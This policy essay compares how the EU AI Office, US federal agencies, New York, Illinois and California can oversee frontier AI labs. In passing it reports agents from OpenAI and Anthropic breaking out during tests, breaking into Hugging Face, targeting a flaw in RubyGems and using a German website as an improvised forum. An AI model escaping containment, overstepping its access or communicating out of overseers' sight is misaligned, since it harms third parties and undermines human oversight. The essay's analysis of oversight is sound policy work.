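The office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* locates them in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which allow three steps:

1. The office asks a developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers are not enough, or it suspects a serious risk, it evaluates the model itself, and the developer must give it access.
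3. It requires the developer to comply or reduce the risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A lab with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, 600 times the maximum penalty under California's SB 53.

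The office can use these powers without visiting San Francisco. Most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to receive the office's letters. A lab that ignored them would risk losing access to a market of 450 million people. But these articles give officials no right to enter a lab's offices or question its engineers there.

The Act also covers little of what a lab does before it sells a model. It exempts research and testing before release, and one of its introductory passages excludes models that a company uses only for internal work, if that work isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights in the EU. SB 53 goes further, because its confidential risk summaries cover models that labs use internally.

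The exemption matters because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both broke out during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts those incidents beyond the office's reach. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). No court has decided the question.

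### What Brussels learned, and from whom

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the office, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the law required it to. California defines an incident more narrowly than Europe does, and none of its disclosure rules applied to the break-in, so only the distant regulator had a legal right to a report.

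OpenAI did not report everything, though. In September outside security researchers revealed that in May its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum.

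The Act does not say clearly how bad an incident must be to count as serious, so the lab is again the first to judge. There is no sign that California's officials, who are thousands of miles closer to OpenAI, heard about RubyGems sooner, although an official with friends at the lab might have.

### From questions to investigations

The AI Office began gently, and evidently it could be friendly to developers from 5,500 miles away. A Commission official promised them "constructive dialogue" in July, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A European association of small technology firms complained that Europe had said nothing about the first autonomous break-in on record. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls supervision before August very cooperative, though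 he saw it from the industry's side, as a partner in a firm that represents developers in the EU.

On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

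By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents about the break-ins. Constantin reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had caused problems, and what the labs had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

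By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, though its spokesperson said publicly only that it was still assessing the labs' replies. California, the host, moved faster. It subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November, though it was using laws and lawyers it already had. The Commission is looking at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but it has not yet fined a lab or restricted a model. It may find it hard to order the recall of a model that thousands of European businesses rely on.

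The Commission has other reasons for caution. Some governments have defended the interests of Mistral, a French developer, and President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. A tariff threat can put pressure on a distant government much as a lab's threat to leave puts pressure on its host.

### Who does the technical work?

Hiring is the office's most obvious weakness. According to Lawfare, a report by the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In 2025 the Commission said the whole AI Office had just over 125 people, and some of them promote AI rather than regulate it. Britain's AISI, which has no enforcement role, already has more than 100 technical specialists.

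The Commission was adding staff when its powers began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. In October it still faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The office now has a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, but the Commission took more than a year to fill the post after announcing it in May 2024.

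Distance explains only part of this. EU bodies normally hire citizens of member states, which rules out most Americans and, since Brexit, most of the British researchers who live a train ride away. The office can get some outside help from its panel of independent scientists, who can alert it to dangerous models, and in 2025 it sought bids for about €9 million of technical assistance.

Without enough specialists, though, the office will depend on what the labs tell it. Pour Demain and other campaign groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself. The office has so far reached only the first of its three steps, asking questions, which a few good lawyers can do. For the second, evaluating a model, it will need engineers who know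 how to do it.

### Washington's testers and investigators

The American government hosts the labs, but its main agencies are about 2,400 miles from them. Its tax base is much broader than California's, so a slump in AI would hurt it less. But the Trump administration wants fast AI development to stay ahead of China, and has opposed state laws that might slow it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American counterpart of AISI. It too tests models before release by agreement with the labs and cannot stop a release. In 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April because of its hacking ability, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House adviser,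 suggested that future models might have to be "proven safe" before release. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme.

Yet the same government took the most drastic step any authority has taken against a frontier model. In June it issued an export control directive on Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic then cut off all its customers. Officials needed neither an AI law nor an office near the company to do this. But they were protecting American security, so the directive is poor evidence of how Washington would treat a model that mainly endangered people abroad.

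The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has acted more like California's attorney general. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. Distance matters little to the FTC when it already knows what to ask for. It has long had a regional office in San Francisco, but its staff are mostly lawyers and economists, and they would need help to judge whether a lab's safeguards work.

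### Can Washington cancel the state laws?

Congress could settle much of the argument by passing a law that overrides the states' rules, which lawyers call preemption. It has come close to trying several times:

- In 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on state AI rules into a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.
- In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.
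- In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override burdensome state laws.
- In June two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years.

The June draft would also write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

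None of this has cancelled SB 53. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The group is broadly right about the president. Federal statutes override state ones, but an executive order can only direct federal officials, and an agency can override a state only where Congress has given it the authority. The task force can still ask a court to strike down a state law, and the threat to funding may deter a small state more than a lawsuit would.

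In early December 2026 there was still no federal law on frontier AI, although OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting a bill. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January will have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, helped by voters' worries about AI and data centres, so a new bill would probably have to offer more protection in return for overriding state laws.

### New York and Illinois write their own rules

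New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to write and publish a plan for preventing catastrophic harm. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS notes that, unlike SB 53, it doesn't protect whistle-blowers. New York would have trouble protecting them because most of the labs' engineers work in California under Californian employment law.

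The more original part of New York's approach is an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. The department knows how to read a company's account of its own risks sceptically. Since 2017 it has required the firms it oversees to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the RAISE Act. It can't have learned much about training frontier models from supervising those firms, so it will have to hire people who understand how it is done.

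DFS has also shown that a regulator can be tough on a company based far away. In August 2012 it accused Standard Chartered, a British bank, of hiding about $250 billion of transactions tied to Iran, and threatened its licence to operate in New York. Losing that licence would have hurt the bank more than it hurt New York, and the bank agreed to pay $340 million within about a week, before federal agencies had finished their own cases. Agarwal and colleagues found state examiners softer than federal ones, but they studied banks that lent to people in the examiners' own state. New York may find it easier to be strict with a Californian lab than with a Wall Street bank.

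New York is not free of AI money, however. Wall Street supplies roughly a fifth of the state's tax revenue, and in 2026 much of Wall Street's business depends on technology shares and offerings like Anthropic's. DFS also charges the firms it supervises for its costs. If it funds its AI office the same way, a handful of labs will pay for the office.

Illinois has no frontier lab, yet it has gone further than California or New York. By June 2026 it had approved SB 315, which makes outside evaluation compulsory for frontier developers. California's legislature dropped a similar duty from SB 53, but New York, which has few labs, also dropped one from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. The Massachusetts bill only requires disclosure. Illinois also acted later, after Mythos had made the dangers more concrete. Hosting labs may make a state more lenient, but a comparison of so few states can't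 show that it does.

The table compares these regulators with California.

| Regulator | Distance from the Bay Area labs | Legal power over labs | Technical staff | Money at stake | Actions by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, Brussels | About 5,500 miles | Strong over models sold in the EU, disputed over testing | Some, but fewer than it needs | Hardly any lab taxes, but the risk of American tariffs | Formal requests to labs, with investigations in preparation |
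| CAISI, near Washington | About 2,400 miles | None, testing is voluntary | Model testers | Small relative to federal revenue | Testing agreements with five developers |
| FTC, Washington | About 2,400 miles, with a San Francisco office | Subpoenas and cases over unfair or deceptive practices | Mostly lawyers and economists | Small relative to federal revenue | Subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI |
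| New York's DFS | About 2,600 miles | Reports and fines from January 2027 | Experienced financial supervisors, but a new AI office | Wall Street taxes, which partly follow AI shares | None yet under the RAISE Act |
| Illinois | About 1,800 miles | Compulsory outside evaluation | No known specialist team | Little | None yet under SB 315 |
| California | Next door, or about 90 miles from Sacramento | Reports, subpoenas and lawsuits | Few specialists | At least 6% of the General Fund from ten technology companies | Subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI |

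A regulator's distance from the labs is not closely related to anything else in the table. The most distant body has the strongest powers designed for AI, and the nearest has acted fastest. CAISI has testers but cannot order anything, and Illinois can order tests but is not known to have anyone who can judge them.

### What only a host can reach

The best argument for regulation by the hosts is that their courts have authority over the people who run the models, which is the reasoning behind California's proposed shutdown power. The EU can take a model off the European market, but that doesn't help if a lab keeps its most dangerous model for its own research. The same is largely true of New York. If the worst risks come from models that labs use internally, only California and the federal government have clear power over the places where labs use them.

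The AI Office has launched a whistle-blower tool that anyone can use from San Francisco. EU law protects people who report breaches in connection with work in Europe, but it probably offers little to an engineer sacked by a Californian company. California's SB 53 may protect her, depending on her job.

California's rules also have effects well beyond the state, because a lab will normally write one safety framework rather than one for each state. That gives some protection to residents of states with no frontier law. CSIS argues that state experiments like California's should inform a federal law instead of being treated as an obstacle to one.

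### Who is harmed and who is paid

The best argument against regulation by the hosts is that most of the people a dangerous model could hurt live somewhere else. None of the 753 people infected by the Massachusetts pharmacy's injections was in Massachusetts. For AI the mismatch could be far larger, and it might distort a host's judgement.

Let B be a model's total benefit to the world and H its total expected harm. A government that cares about everyone allows the model if B is greater than H. A host that counts only its own residents allows it if b × B is greater than h × H, where b and h are the host's shares of the benefit and the harm. It will therefore tolerate harm up to b/h times the benefit.

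California has about 0.5% of the world's people. Suppose, for illustration, that it would suffer 0.5% of a model's harm but receive 10% of the benefit, because the companies, salaries and taxes are there. If it weighed only its own share, it would accept a model whose expected harm was up to 20 times its benefit. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If it suffered 4% of the harm and received half of the benefit, it would accept harm up to 12.5 times the benefit. Moving the decision from Sacramento to Washington would help only partly, because most of the people at risk would still be abroad.

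A distant regulator has the opposite bias. The EU has about 5.5% of the world's people. If it bore that share of the harm but received only 3% of the benefit, it would reject some models whose benefits were 1.8 times their harms. Users benefit from AI wherever they live, so b and h should be closer everywhere, and both errors smaller, than in these examples.

Californians also care about people elsewhere. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI arose from a break-in at a company in New York. The state also relies on taxes from technology shares, which gives it a selfish reason to prevent disasters. These motives are strongest after a public incident. Before one, when a regulator is deciding how closely to examine a lab, the people most at risk elsewhere have no vote in California and usually don't know there is anything to complain about.

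### Should one state set terms for everyone?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, makes a different case against California in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*. He argues that the US Constitution leaves matters affecting the whole country's stability to the federal government, and that a state can't claim them just because Congress has been slow. He adds that each state's authority ends at its border, however large its economy, and that Americans should not live under rules made by legislators they can't vote out.

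In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, including pigs raised in other states. Frazier argues that AI differs in practice because a farmer can build a new pen for the Californian market, but a lab can't afford to train a second frontier model for it. If California changes how a lab trains its model, everyone gets the changed model. He would have Congress govern the development of frontier models and leave the states to regulate how people use them, including by policing deceptive practices.

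Frazier's objection has little force against existing state laws, because they barely touch training. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make labs publish plans and report incidents. CSIS found that the American bills and the main international frameworks share four core duties: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and taking measures to reduce them. A lab could meet most of these duties with one well-written document. The objection would have much more force against California's November proposals, which include testing during training and a cap on AI that designs its successors. In the state's lawsuit, Frazier would allow the claim that OpenAI misled the public but probably not a claim about how it develops models.

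American courts also don't generally treat federal silence the way he does. In the pork case, the Supreme Court held that a state law isn't invalid merely because it has practical effects elsewhere. States may usually act until Congress does, and Congress has had since at least 2023 to pass a frontier AI law. Overriding the states before a federal replacement exists would leave the public with the FTC's general powers, CAISI's voluntary tests and whatever the labs promise. A federal law with inspectors and penalties would be a much stronger reason for California to give way.

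Frazier's point about consent is harder to answer, but it applies to lax rules as well as strict ones. A Texan can't vote out Californian legislators, whether they slow a useful model or ignore a dangerous one. People in Germany can't vote for Congress, yet OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website. If nobody should live under AI rules made by politicians they didn't elect, Washington shouldn't make them for Europeans any more than Sacramento should for Texans. The AI Act gives Europeans some say over the models that labs sell them, but almost none over the ones that labs keep in San Francisco.
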